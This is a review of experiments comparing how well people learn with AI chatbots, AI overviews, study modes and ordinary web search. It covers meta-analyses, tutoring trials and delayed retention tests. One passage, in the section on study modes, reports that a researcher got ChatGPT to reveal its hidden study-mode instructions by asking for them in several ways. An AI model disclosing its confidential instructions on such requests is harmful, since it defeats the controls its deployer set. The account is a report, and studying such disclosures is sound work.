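Cognitive load theory gives a reason to expect a benefit, but these results don't show one. The chatbot users had attention to spare, yet if anything they remembered slightly less. They didn't know about the test, however, so they had little reason to use that attention for learning. In the 2026 study, the chatbot group copied and pasted their entire answer 58% of the time, compared with 49% for the web group. Someone who wanted to understand heat pumps might use more of that spare attention to learn.

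In the 2026 study, chatbot users who also checked the web did better on the memory questions, which fits the idea of an overview as a starting point. The 17 who checked something at least once got 51.2% right, about the same as the web group, while the ten who never checked got 29.8%. But people chose whether to check, so those who did may just have been more interested or conscientious, and ten people is a very small group.

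A larger experiment, *Search or Chat* (2026), also found no clear loss or gain. Its 194 participants learned about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot built on a language model. The preregistered comparison found no significant difference in how well they reasoned about the topic or how far they expanded their arguments. Chatbot users spent more time with their tool than search users did, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning when they had summaries. Perhaps a conversation holds people's attention longer than a finished summary. If so, chatbot studies may overstate how well people learn from summaries.

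### What happens when researchers pool the trials

An experiment with 60 people can easily miss a modest gain or loss, so researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025. On average, achievement and learning were moderately to much higher among students who used language models than among those who didn't. Most of the studies were short and did not test students again later. Teaching methods also varied between studies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of the teaching.

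Voinea and colleagues compare these findings with research on pocket calculators, which once caused similar fears. Students' mathematics generally stayed as good as before or improved slightly with calculators, and the gains were largest in courses that teachers had designed around them. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means, while a language model can do both for her.

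*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 randomised trials with 4,911 students of medicine, nursing and related subjects. In 38 of the trials, students used language models, mainly ChatGPT 3.5 and 4. Twelve trials, with 955 students, measured theoretical knowledge after students had used a language model as a personal learning aid. The average gain was 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average student with the AI tool ahead of about 70% of the comparison group.

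That average combines very different results. Lai and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, from 0.13 to 0.94, shows the uncertainty about the average across all settings. But a teacher deciding whether to use such a tool needs to know what might happen in their own classroom. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would be expected to fall 95% of the time, ran from −0.81 to 1.88. At the bottom of that range, about 79% of the comparison group would outscore the average student with the AI tool. At the top, only about 3% would.

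If the effects in different classrooms follow a bell curve, this interval implies that students would learn less with the AI tool in roughly one new classroom in five. More trials would make the average more precise but would not reduce the variation between classrooms. Lai and colleagues tested whether field of study, region or having one session rather than several explained this variation, but none did so consistently.

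Lai and colleagues rate their certainty about even the average as very low. In seven of the twelve trials, the people enrolling students may have been able to foresee which group the next student would join, so they could have steered keener students towards the AI group, perhaps without meaning to. When the reviewers removed those seven trials, the remaining five no longer showed a significant gain. The seven trials may have exaggerated the benefit, or the other five may have been too few to detect it. The reviewers also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 11 trials of generative AI in medical education, which found no clear difference in knowledge.

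Learning aids based on language models raised students' confidence more dependably than their knowledge. Across seven trials, confidence rose by 0.91 standard deviations, with a prediction interval from 0.05 to 1.77, the only one in the review that lay entirely above zero. These trials, too, had serious weaknesses.

### From tutoring to exploring alone

The main objection to using these averages to support AI overviews is that most of the students weren't doing what Ruth does. The learning aids in Lai and colleagues' review were conversational tutors that answered questions and gave individual feedback, usually as part of a course. Ruth isn't taking a course, and nobody will notice if she misunderstands the compressor. The review's closest category to AI overviews is language models that generate explanations, cases and study guides. Only three trials measured knowledge after students used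 these, and the prediction interval ran from −2.96 to 4.93, so a similar trial could find a large gain or a large loss.

The comparison groups were also different, with most receiving ordinary teaching. Four trials included both a group that used the institution's own materials and a group that searched online, and Lai and colleagues used the first group as the comparison. This was sensible for a review of teaching methods, but it makes the averages a poor guide to whether a beginner learns more from an overview than from a list of links.

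Only five of the 66 trials tested students again between one week and three months after the teaching. An immediate gain may not last, as Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders showed.

A defender of the view could reply that an overview only has to be a good start. It might work like an advance organiser, a short preview that helps readers organise the details they learn later. AI search also helps people reach decisions faster, and they could use the time they save for further reading. To test this, researchers would need to give one group an overview followed by web pages and another group only web pages, with the same total time, then test both groups a few weeks later. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar sequence but did not try it, since each student studied each topic with a single tool.

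The reply also depends on people going on to read something else, but most of Melumad and Yun's participants did not do so when their summaries had links. If Ruth closes the tab after reading the overview, everything she learns about heat pumps that day will have come from it.

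## The view that the effect depends on what the learner still has to do

People who hold the third view think AI text does harm when it replaces thinking that the learner needed to do, but isn't harmful in itself. Suppose Ruth reads the paragraph about heat pumps and then tries to tell her neighbour how freezing air can warm a house. She finds that she can't explain why the refrigerant has to be colder than the air, and goes back to ask. On this view, she will learn more than someone who only reads the paragraph.

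Melumad and Yun found that people gave thinner advice after reading summaries, while Yang and colleagues found no clear loss with ChatGPT. This view could explain the difference, since only Yang's students had to take notes and draw a map as they learned. Supporters accept the generation effect but add that people can still produce plenty of their own material after reading a summary.

The psychologist Michelene Chi gave the idea a more exact form in 2009, which Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, apply to chatbots. Chi ranked learning activities by what the learner does:

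- In passive learning, Ruth reads the overview and does nothing else with it.
- In active learning, she works with the words in front of her, for example by paraphrasing the main points.
- In constructive learning, she produces something the text didn't contain, such as her own explanation of why a heat pump has to work harder on a colder night.
- In interactive learning, she and a partner develop ideas together, and both contribute something of substance.

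Chi expected people to learn more at each step of her ranking. By her standard, a long chat in which the model supplies all the ideas is not interactive. Having a ranking in advance also helps make the view testable, because otherwise anyone could call a way of using AI "active" once they knew it had worked.

### Hints and answers

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the clearest contrast between two kinds of tool. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with their usual materials, with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hint-giving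 one did about as well as that group. Teachers had also supplied the hint-giving chatbot with correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes, which may explain part of the difference.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar loss among adults. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans through Prolific for three experiments with GPT-5, two on fractions and one on reading. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

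Of the three tasks, the reading task is most like exploring a subject. Participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example, about whether adding lanes to a road relieves traffic, and chose how the second writer would probably respond to the first. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the texts, the question and the possible answers, so participants could get the answer with almost no effort. The other group had only general reading tips. Everyone then answered three new questions alone.

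Liu and colleagues analysed the results of 168 people. Those who had used AI got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the others. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.73. The AI users also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before.

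The final questions were about new texts, so they measured how well people read after relying on AI, not what they had learned from it. The group without AI had also just practised on five similar questions. Lost practice and lost motivation could each explain the result. The test came straight afterwards, so it can't show whether either effect would last even an hour.

The second fractions experiment is the only one for which Liu and colleagues report how people used the AI. Of the 308 people with GPT-5, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems, which they did without it. Another 27% had mainly asked for hints or clarifications, and they solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group that never had AI. The people who asked for hints or clarifications were also less likely to skip problems than those who asked for answers. As in the Turkish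 trial, people who got hints seem to have avoided the harm without gaining anything.

### Taking notes alongside a chatbot

Kreijkes and colleagues tested what happens when learners who use a chatbot also write something of their own. Between March and July 2024, they ran an experiment in seven English secondary schools and analysed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15. Each pupil studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil used a chatbot running GPT-3.5 Turbo for one passage. For the other, about half took notes without the chatbot and the rest took notes while using it. Three days later, they all took an unannounced test.

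The comprehension questions required pupils to connect different parts of a passage and infer things it only implied. Pupils who tried notes alone averaged 4.89 out of 12 after taking notes and 4.00 after using the chatbot. Those who tried combining notes with the chatbot averaged 4.11 with the combination and 3.80 with the chatbot alone. Scores for remembering facts followed the same pattern. When pupils wrote down everything they could recall, they did better after notes alone than after the chatbot, but the combination made no difference compared with the chatbot alone.

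Comparing pupils who used the chatbot with and without taking notes is the better test of this view, because the model was the same and only the pupils' task changed. Adding notes improved comprehension by only about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for notes alone. Perhaps the two activities competed for attention, since pupils sent an average of six messages when they also had to take notes and nine when they didn't. Pupils could also paste the chatbot's words into their notes, which would have left them with less to do.

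Pupils spent about a minute longer on the passage when they took notes, but time spent did not predict their scores, so the extra time alone does not explain why notes helped.

Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read the passages, so the chatbot may have helped pupils, but less than taking notes did. About half of the pupils said they often or always took notes when learning, while only about 15% said they used a language model that often, so they had much more practice with note-taking. The chatbot also explained a passage that people had written, whereas readers of an AI overview learn from text that the model wrote.

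### Six ways of using the same assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) let people choose how much work to hand over to an AI assistant. They did the research through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, but the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them had the AI assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards they all took a 27-point quiz without AI.

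The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower. A gap of that size would put the average programmer without AI ahead of about 77% of those with it. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

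| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
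| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The programmers without AI averaged roughly two thirds, so the more thoughtful AI users scored about as well as they did, but not clearly better.

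Both people in the top group let the assistant write their code, as did the people who scored 39%, but only the top group then made sure they understood it. Because the group had just two people, one lucky or unusually able person could have raised its average substantially.

Being busy isn't enough to learn. The bottom group sent between 5 and 15 messages and took the longest, but they asked the assistant to solve their problems rather than explain them. Some programmers typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer but didn't lead to noticeably better quiz scores. Message or keystroke counts would therefore have been a poor measure of these programmers' engagement.

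The programmers without AI also ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is partly why they learned more. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them required learning something about it. The gap between the two groups was widest on questions about finding errors. Bjork might consider fixing such errors a good example of a desirable difficulty.

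Writing a question can be useful work too. Some participants spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording it, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that this may have helped them understand the task. If so, Ruth would miss some useful thinking by choosing a suggested question instead of writing her own.

Which task a learner hands over also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, partly because students spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Supporters of this view would expect Ruth to gain in the same way from handing over chores, and to learn more from a topic map she could edit than from a fixed one, because she would still do some of the organising.

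### A search assistant that asks questions

If AI is only harmful when it does the thinking for learners, an obvious solution is an assistant that leaves the thinking to them. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built one for web search using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It taught by asking questions (the Socratic method) and encouraged people to look up who was behind a website and to read through the search results before clicking on one.

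The researchers gave 261 people a medical question with a yes or no answer, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group had ordinary search results, another also had an AI overview, and a third had the overview and the Socratic assistant. The researchers made the overview give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the question itself, to find out who would rely on the overview.

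Of the people who had only ordinary search results, 66% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who also had the overview and 52% of those who had both the overview and the assistant. Bink and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have helped people resist the wrong overview. That is possible, but their main analysis did not compare the two overview groups with each other. It compared each with ordinary search, and only the group without the assistant differed significantly.

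All but three of the 92 people who had the assistant tried it, usually before searching, and their conversations averaged about three minutes. But only 42% of them went on to open a search result, compared with 64% of those who had just the overview and 85% of those with ordinary results. Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. The assistant told people to look at more sources, but talking to it seems to have used up the time or patience they needed to do so.

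Many users preferred efficiency to questions. One complained that the assistant "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Another told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others enjoyed the questions, including one who said that being asked instead of told "felt like active learning".

The task may have made the assistant look worse than it is. Participants got £1 for what the researchers expected to be seven minutes' work, and people who need a yes or no answer usually don't want a lesson. Someone like Ruth, who wants to understand something, might have more patience. The assistant was also meant to teach people to judge information for themselves, but nobody tested whether they searched better the next time.

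### How study modes work

The main chatbots now have settings based on a similar idea. According to Glasp (2026), a company that sells study software, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google followed with Guided Learning for Gemini in August. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) promises "step by step guidance instead of quick answers". Pearson's *What is Gemini’s ‘Guided Learning’ and ChatGPT’s ‘Study mode’?* (2026) says both tools are meant to slow students down.

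If Ruth asked an ordinary chatbot how a heat pump works in winter, it would explain. ChatGPT's study mode might first ask her which way heat flows when a cold fluid meets slightly warmer air, and give her a hint if she was stuck, before explaining the compressor. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that if she demanded the answer, ChatGPT would remind her that she would learn more by working it out.

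At its launch, ChatGPT's study mode used the ordinary model with a set of instructions written by OpenAI, rather than a specially trained model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, got ChatGPT to print what appear to be those instructions by asking for them in a few different ways. OpenAI's stated aims for the instructions include encouraging participation, managing cognitive load and getting students to reflect on their own thinking. The company acknowledged that this approach would cause some mistakes and inconsistent behaviour, and planned to train later models to teach in this way. Study mode illustrates this view well, since a page of instructions can make a model that normally gives answers act more like a tutor.

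It is unclear whether people learn more this way. Edtech Insiders' *Study Modes* describes an informal trial of all three companies' modes, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. The chatbots asked several questions at once and usually answered a short question with at least 150 to 200 words. Answers that long leave the student less to work out.

Trials of other teaching tools give some indirect evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 papers with strong causal evidence. It concluded that tools designed for teaching, such as tutors that reason step by step instead of giving answers, show more promise than general chatbots. The November update, also titled *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026), covers 52 papers but still warns against generalising broadly from them to American schools.

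An AI tool built for teaching can still lower students' grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues (a different Liu from the one who studied persistence), reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations, a very large drop. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts a disappointing college trial like this one with another by the same researcher, in which a little maths practice with AI showed signs of helping struggling middle school pupils.

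*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports better results for 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for doing well. An AI tutor improved their learning without reducing how much they read. Together with the Maryland trial, this fits the idea that a tutor helps when students keep doing their own work and hurts when they stop. But the tools, courses and incentives all differed between the studies, so the pattern is only suggestive.

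### Learners can avoid the extra work

Ruth could turn study mode off mid-conversation and get her answer at once, as Axios points out. She could also open another chatbot. Even if people learn more when they have more to do, they may not choose to do the extra work.

The experiments give reason to worry that learners will let the AI do the work. Liu, Christian and colleagues told participants that they could ask for hints, answers or solutions, and most asked for answers. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers began by asking questions but later left the coding to the AI. Among the English pupils who compared the chatbot with notes, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning although they had learned less with it. But half of the pupils who used the chatbot and notes together preferred the combination, which took more work, and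 only 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason for preferring the chatbot alone was that it did the work for them.

Outside experiments, people seem to depend heavily on self-discipline when they learn with AI. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Their main defence against this was their own attitude to using AI. Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, describes research at the University of Southern California that found most students used tools like ChatGPT as shortcuts unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use.

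A teacher can make the extra work part of an assignment, much as Yang and colleagues did with their notes and maps. Ruth has no teacher, and if a search engine made her write an explanation before showing her the next result, she would soon switch to a competitor. Liu, Christian and colleagues therefore doubt that Socratic chatbots will solve the problem. They call such measures "band-aids" and would prefer companies to put people's long-term abilities ahead of their immediate satisfaction when building AI systems. But they also think Socratic AI is worth testing because of their own results for hints.

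### Thoughtful users may have been different from the start

When people choose how to use AI, those who use it thoughtfully may already be more able or more interested. In the fractions experiment, 37 of the people who had access to GPT-5 said they never used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. The group that never had AI solved 77%. Both groups had worked through the problems on their own, so the way they practised can't easily explain the gap. The 37 were probably more capable or more determined to begin with.

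A short test beforehand had not revealed this, since the two groups did about equally well on its three easy problems. Liu, Christian and colleagues used the same test to argue that people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints had started out with similar skill and motivation. If the test missed a difference between the first two groups, it could also have missed one between these, and the researchers say that their comparisons between kinds of use are not necessarily causal.

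The programmers' results have the same weakness. Programmers who already understand similar libraries can more easily ask good conceptual questions about Trio, and those who are completely lost may have little choice but to ask the assistant to fix everything. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* offers supporters a partial answer. In that 2026 experiment, people studied Python or game theory with or without GPT-4o and then took an exam without it. Some people had an advantage because of their background, which the researchers attribute to how they behaved while learning. If they are right, other learners might benefit from copying that behaviour, but testing this would require teaching it to some of them and not others.

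Bastani et al. and Kreijkes et al. avoided the problem by assigning students to conditions instead of letting them choose how to work. Hints prevented a loss in the Turkish trial, and taking notes slightly improved comprehension for the English pupils who also had a chatbot. Both results support the view, but the effects are much smaller than the gap among the programmers, where the three more thoughtful groups scored about twice as high as the other three. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the programmers themselves.

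## Does the loss show up on tests, and does it last?

Melumad and Yun's participants wrote thinner advice after reading summaries and felt that they had learned less. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad calls this "shallower knowledge", but people can know a subject well and still write little about it. They also misjudge their own learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with and without AI rated their knowledge almost equally after studying, although those with AI did better on the test. Researchers therefore need to test people's knowledge, preferably again later, to find out whether summaries leave them knowing less. Those who have done so disagree.

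### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting*, studied people learning in their own time over more than a week. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and randomly assigned half to ChatGPT and half to Google. The topic was nutrition and meal planning, which the participants already knew moderately well. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to remove the AI overview, and sent screenshots to prove it. The ChatGPT group used the public website, with whatever model OpenAI was serving at the time.

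On each of eight weekdays, participants received a subtopic, such as how to read a nutrition label. They spent at least 10 minutes learning about it with their tool, and the researchers asked them to spend another 20 minutes writing a diary entry about how they had looked for information.

The final test had 13 scored questions. Nine were multiple-choice, and the other four asked people to compare two meal plans, pick a granola bar for hikers, improve a lunch and plan three breakfasts. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of a possible 17 and the Google group 12.86, although the ChatGPT group had done slightly better on a three-question test beforehand.

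The standard deviations were 2.32 and 2.21, which pool to about 2.25. The standardised effect size, d, is therefore:

d = (12.86 − 11.62) / 2.25 ≈ 0.55

An effect of that size would put the average Google user ahead of about 71% of the ChatGPT users. But the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 1.24, so the result is compatible with anything from a small advantage for ChatGPT to a very large one for Google.

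Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is one-sided, meaning it counts only chance results that favour Google. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large results favouring ChatGPT, gives about 0.14 and is fairer here because other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Even if the true effect were 0.55, an experiment with groups this small would reach significance only about one time in three.

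The groups were small because most people didn't finish. Of the 40 people assigned to each group, 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study. Some gave up on the diaries and screenshots, and the researchers removed others whose entries stayed poor despite feedback. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, apart from chance differences, but it doesn't ensure that the people who finished were comparable.

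It is hard to say which group the difference in dropout favoured. Mittal and colleagues think the higher dropout among ChatGPT users fits with the frustration these users recorded in their diaries. If so, those who stayed may have been unusually patient, and the true loss could be larger than the measured loss. But 76% of the Google users who finished had completed university or college, compared with 57% of the ChatGPT users, which could have raised the Google group's scores regardless of the tool.

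### Yogurt labels and plant protein

Much of the gap came from two multiple-choice questions. In one, participants saw the label of a flavoured yogurt and chose the most accurate interpretation of it. The correct answer was that manufacturers had added 10 of the 18 grams of sugar and the rest came from the ingredients. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group got this right. Afterwards, 57% of the ChatGPT group did, compared with 95% of the Google group, although one of the eight days of learning was about labels.

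For the other question, people compared animal and plant sources of protein. In the ChatGPT group, 21% knew that many food traditions combine plant proteins to get a better mix of amino acids, as did 57% of the Google group.

Together, these questions account for about 0.74 of the 1.24-point gap between the groups. On the other 11 questions combined, the groups differed by about half a point. Mittal and colleagues rightly call their question-by-question analysis exploratory. They tested nine questions separately, which made it more likely that a gap would appear by chance, and neither result would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

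The diaries make the gaps more believable. One ChatGPT user wished for "an example of a real nutrition label", and another fetched packets from the pantry to practise on. A third noticed that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". These comments suggest ChatGPT users lacked some useful material, which is a different problem from skipping useful effort. A chatbot that showed real labels might solve the first problem without making users work harder.

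### Meal plans instead of principles

Mittal and colleagues also coded 98 diary entries from ChatGPT users and 140 from Google users, leaving out the first day.

| What the entry described | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow query, often about the person's own needs | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Selecting information by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
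| Selecting it by type, such as level of detail or format | 0% | 10% |
| Taking away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

The last two rows may matter most for learning. One person asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient (protein, fat and carbohydrate) a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT replied with a meal plan and offered a grocery list. A Google user with a similar question learned from a dietitian's blog that carbohydrates should supply 45% to 65% of a day's calories. Those percentages help with any meal, not just the ones on a meal plan. The ChatGPT user intended to keep using it for meal plans after the study. Ruth's equivalent would be asking how well heat pumps work in winter and getting a shortlist of models to buy.

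Browsing could help in a similar way, since people may come across things they didn't know to ask about. But the entries came from only 35 people, who may have browsed or selected information without writing it down. Mittal and colleagues don't claim that these habits caused the difference in scores.

### No clear difference on familiar debates

The 194 participants in *Search or Chat* showed no such gap. Each was given one of four statements, such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms" or "Bottled water should be banned". They listed arguments for and against it and explained their own position, both before and after researching it for as long as they liked with either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini.

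The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on two measures. One was the number of arguments people listed only afterwards, which averaged 2.77 for chatbot users and 2.58 for search users. The other was a critical reasoning score from 0 to 4, based on how coherent people's explanations were and how many perspectives they mentioned. Chatbot users averaged 2.82 and search users 2.85. The two groups also felt they had learned about the same amount, unlike Melumad and Yun's participants.

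The researchers changed one measure after seeing the data. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before from the number they listed afterwards, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. This was a sensible replacement, and it didn't affect the reasoning scores. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, and its scores closely matched those of a researcher who scored 20 of the responses by hand.

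The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Judging from the published averages, the chatbot could still have lowered reasoning scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A loss of that size would fit the nutrition results, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

This null result may not apply to a subject that is new to the learner. Most adults have already heard the main arguments about school uniforms, so they have less to learn from either tool. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing less established debates.

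A debate is also easier to learn in pieces than a process like the refrigerant cycle. Someone who misunderstands one argument about bottled water can still understand the next, but if Ruth doesn't see why the refrigerant must be colder than the outside air, the rest of the cycle won't make much sense to her. Counting arguments would not reveal that kind of gap.

### The same students with both tools

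Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, chose topics much more like Ruth's. They asked 20 university students, many of them studying business, to learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The versions they used predated AI answers in Google's results and web search in ChatGPT. The students had up to 10 minutes to write what they already knew, 10 to learn and 10 to write a new essay.

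Two science teachers graded the essays on seven qualities without knowing which tool the students had used. The essays improved considerably with both tools, and their total, depth and breadth scores did not differ significantly between tools. Accuracy did differ, averaging 4.08 out of 5 after ChatGPT and 3.60 after Google. This is encouraging because ChatGPT is known for making things up, but it was the only significant difference among the seven qualities, and the test of all seven together was not significant.

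Divekar and colleagues let students consult their notes while writing so that the essays would show how well they combined ideas rather than how much they had memorised. The essays are therefore weak evidence of what the students would have known the next morning. Few students simply copied; only four of the 40 essays came mostly from notes. With 20 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in depth.

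Guan and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, compared Microsoft's Bing search engine with its AI assistant, Bing Copilot. The five students rated their learning higher with Copilot, but in interviews one said Bing had taught them more because it took more searching and reading, and another thought searching had led to deeper understanding. Guan and Wang gave no knowledge test and describe the study as a pilot, so it can't show which tool taught more. It also suggests how unreliable self-reports can be, since the same few people seemed to favour Copilot in their ratings and Bing in their interviews.

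### Tests given days or weeks later

Contractor and Reyes provide the best evidence of learning that lasts. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They rated their prior knowledge of their topic at 1.5 out of 10. One group could use AI, mainly ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The other could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but not AI.

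On a test immediately afterwards, the group without AI got 56.3% right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations, according to the October 2026 version of the paper). A week later, the group without AI got 50.0% right, and the gain from AI was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The students also wrote a second essay that week without any help. Graders rated the essays of those who had originally had AI about 0.24 standard deviations higher, but this difference also fell just short of significance.

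Some students cheated on the first test, and those with AI admitted to it more often. Excluding the students who admitted cheating reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. A week later, 97% of the students came back for the second test and nobody cheated. The later results are less certain statistically, but they aren't affected by cheating on the test.

Unlike Ruth, these students all received a link to an introductory article of about 1,300 words. The experiment shows that AI can help people who also have a good text to start from, but not that an AI overview can replace that text.

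Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a loss instead. They analysed results from 55 computer science students who did three introductory programming tasks with either ChatGPT-4.5 or web search without AI. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89% compared with 69%, but remembered less of the material. They scored 41% on an immediate recall test and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the search users.

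The programming experiment found a loss and Contractor and Reyes's experiment found a gain, but neither found clear evidence that the groups forgot at different rates. The loss was 12 points at first and 13 two days later. The gain roughly halved, but that drop could be due to chance. In both experiments, the later difference seems to come mostly from how much people learned initially.

Results are less consistent after longer delays. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study AI with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test after 45 days. Those who studied without it scored higher, by a margin of 11%. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Google and an electronic textbook. ChatGPT and Google users did better at first on tests of knowledge and understanding, but three weeks later they had fallen to the textbook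 group's level. Because ChatGPT and Google users declined together, the study gives no reason to prefer either tool. Yang and colleagues' two-week test also found no significant difference between the two.

In *Althea* (2026), people judged whether claims were true, some of them using an AI fact-checking tool. At the follow-up, those who had searched for themselves were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who had read AI summaries and 49.3% for a control group. But only 46% of the searchers came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. The searchers who returned may have been the most diligent, which could explain some or all of their lead.

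### Tests taken with the tool still open

A test can also hide a loss if people can use AI while they take it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention on supervised tests fell for the problems AI can easily solve, relative to the others. On unsupervised tests it appeared to improve, and the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, most likely because students were using AI during those tests.

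Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, gave 96 vocational students a workplace problem about the rules for returning online purchases, then a similar one, and deliberately let them keep their tools. Students who had both ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3) and Bing did better on the second problem than those who had only one. This suggests the two tools work well together, but Ma and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what the students could do without them.

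The table compares the main experiments in this section.

| Study | Familiarity of topic | AI tool | Time | Measure | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Moderate | ChatGPT website | At least 10 minutes a day for 8 days | 13-question test | After the 8 days | Google higher, not significant |
| *Search or Chat* | High | GPT-5 mini | No limit | New arguments, critical reasoning | None | No significant difference |
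| Divekar and colleagues | Low | ChatGPT | Up to 10 minutes | Essay with notes | None | Similar overall, ChatGPT more accurate |
| Guan and Wang | Probably low | Bing Copilot | About 30 minutes for the whole session | Self-rating | None | Copilot higher, five people |
| Contractor and Reyes | Low | Mainly GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Test and essay without AI | None and 1 week | AI higher, less certain after a week |
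| Bergh and Vassar | Introductory programming | ChatGPT-4.5 | Three tasks | Recall test | None and 2 days | Search higher both times |
| Barcaui | Course material on AI | ChatGPT | Students' own choice | Surprise test | 45 days | Study without AI higher |

Beginners gained from AI in one experiment but showed little overall difference in another, and the tool that led to better scores on delayed tests varied. Neither familiarity with the topic nor the delay before testing clearly explains these mixed results.

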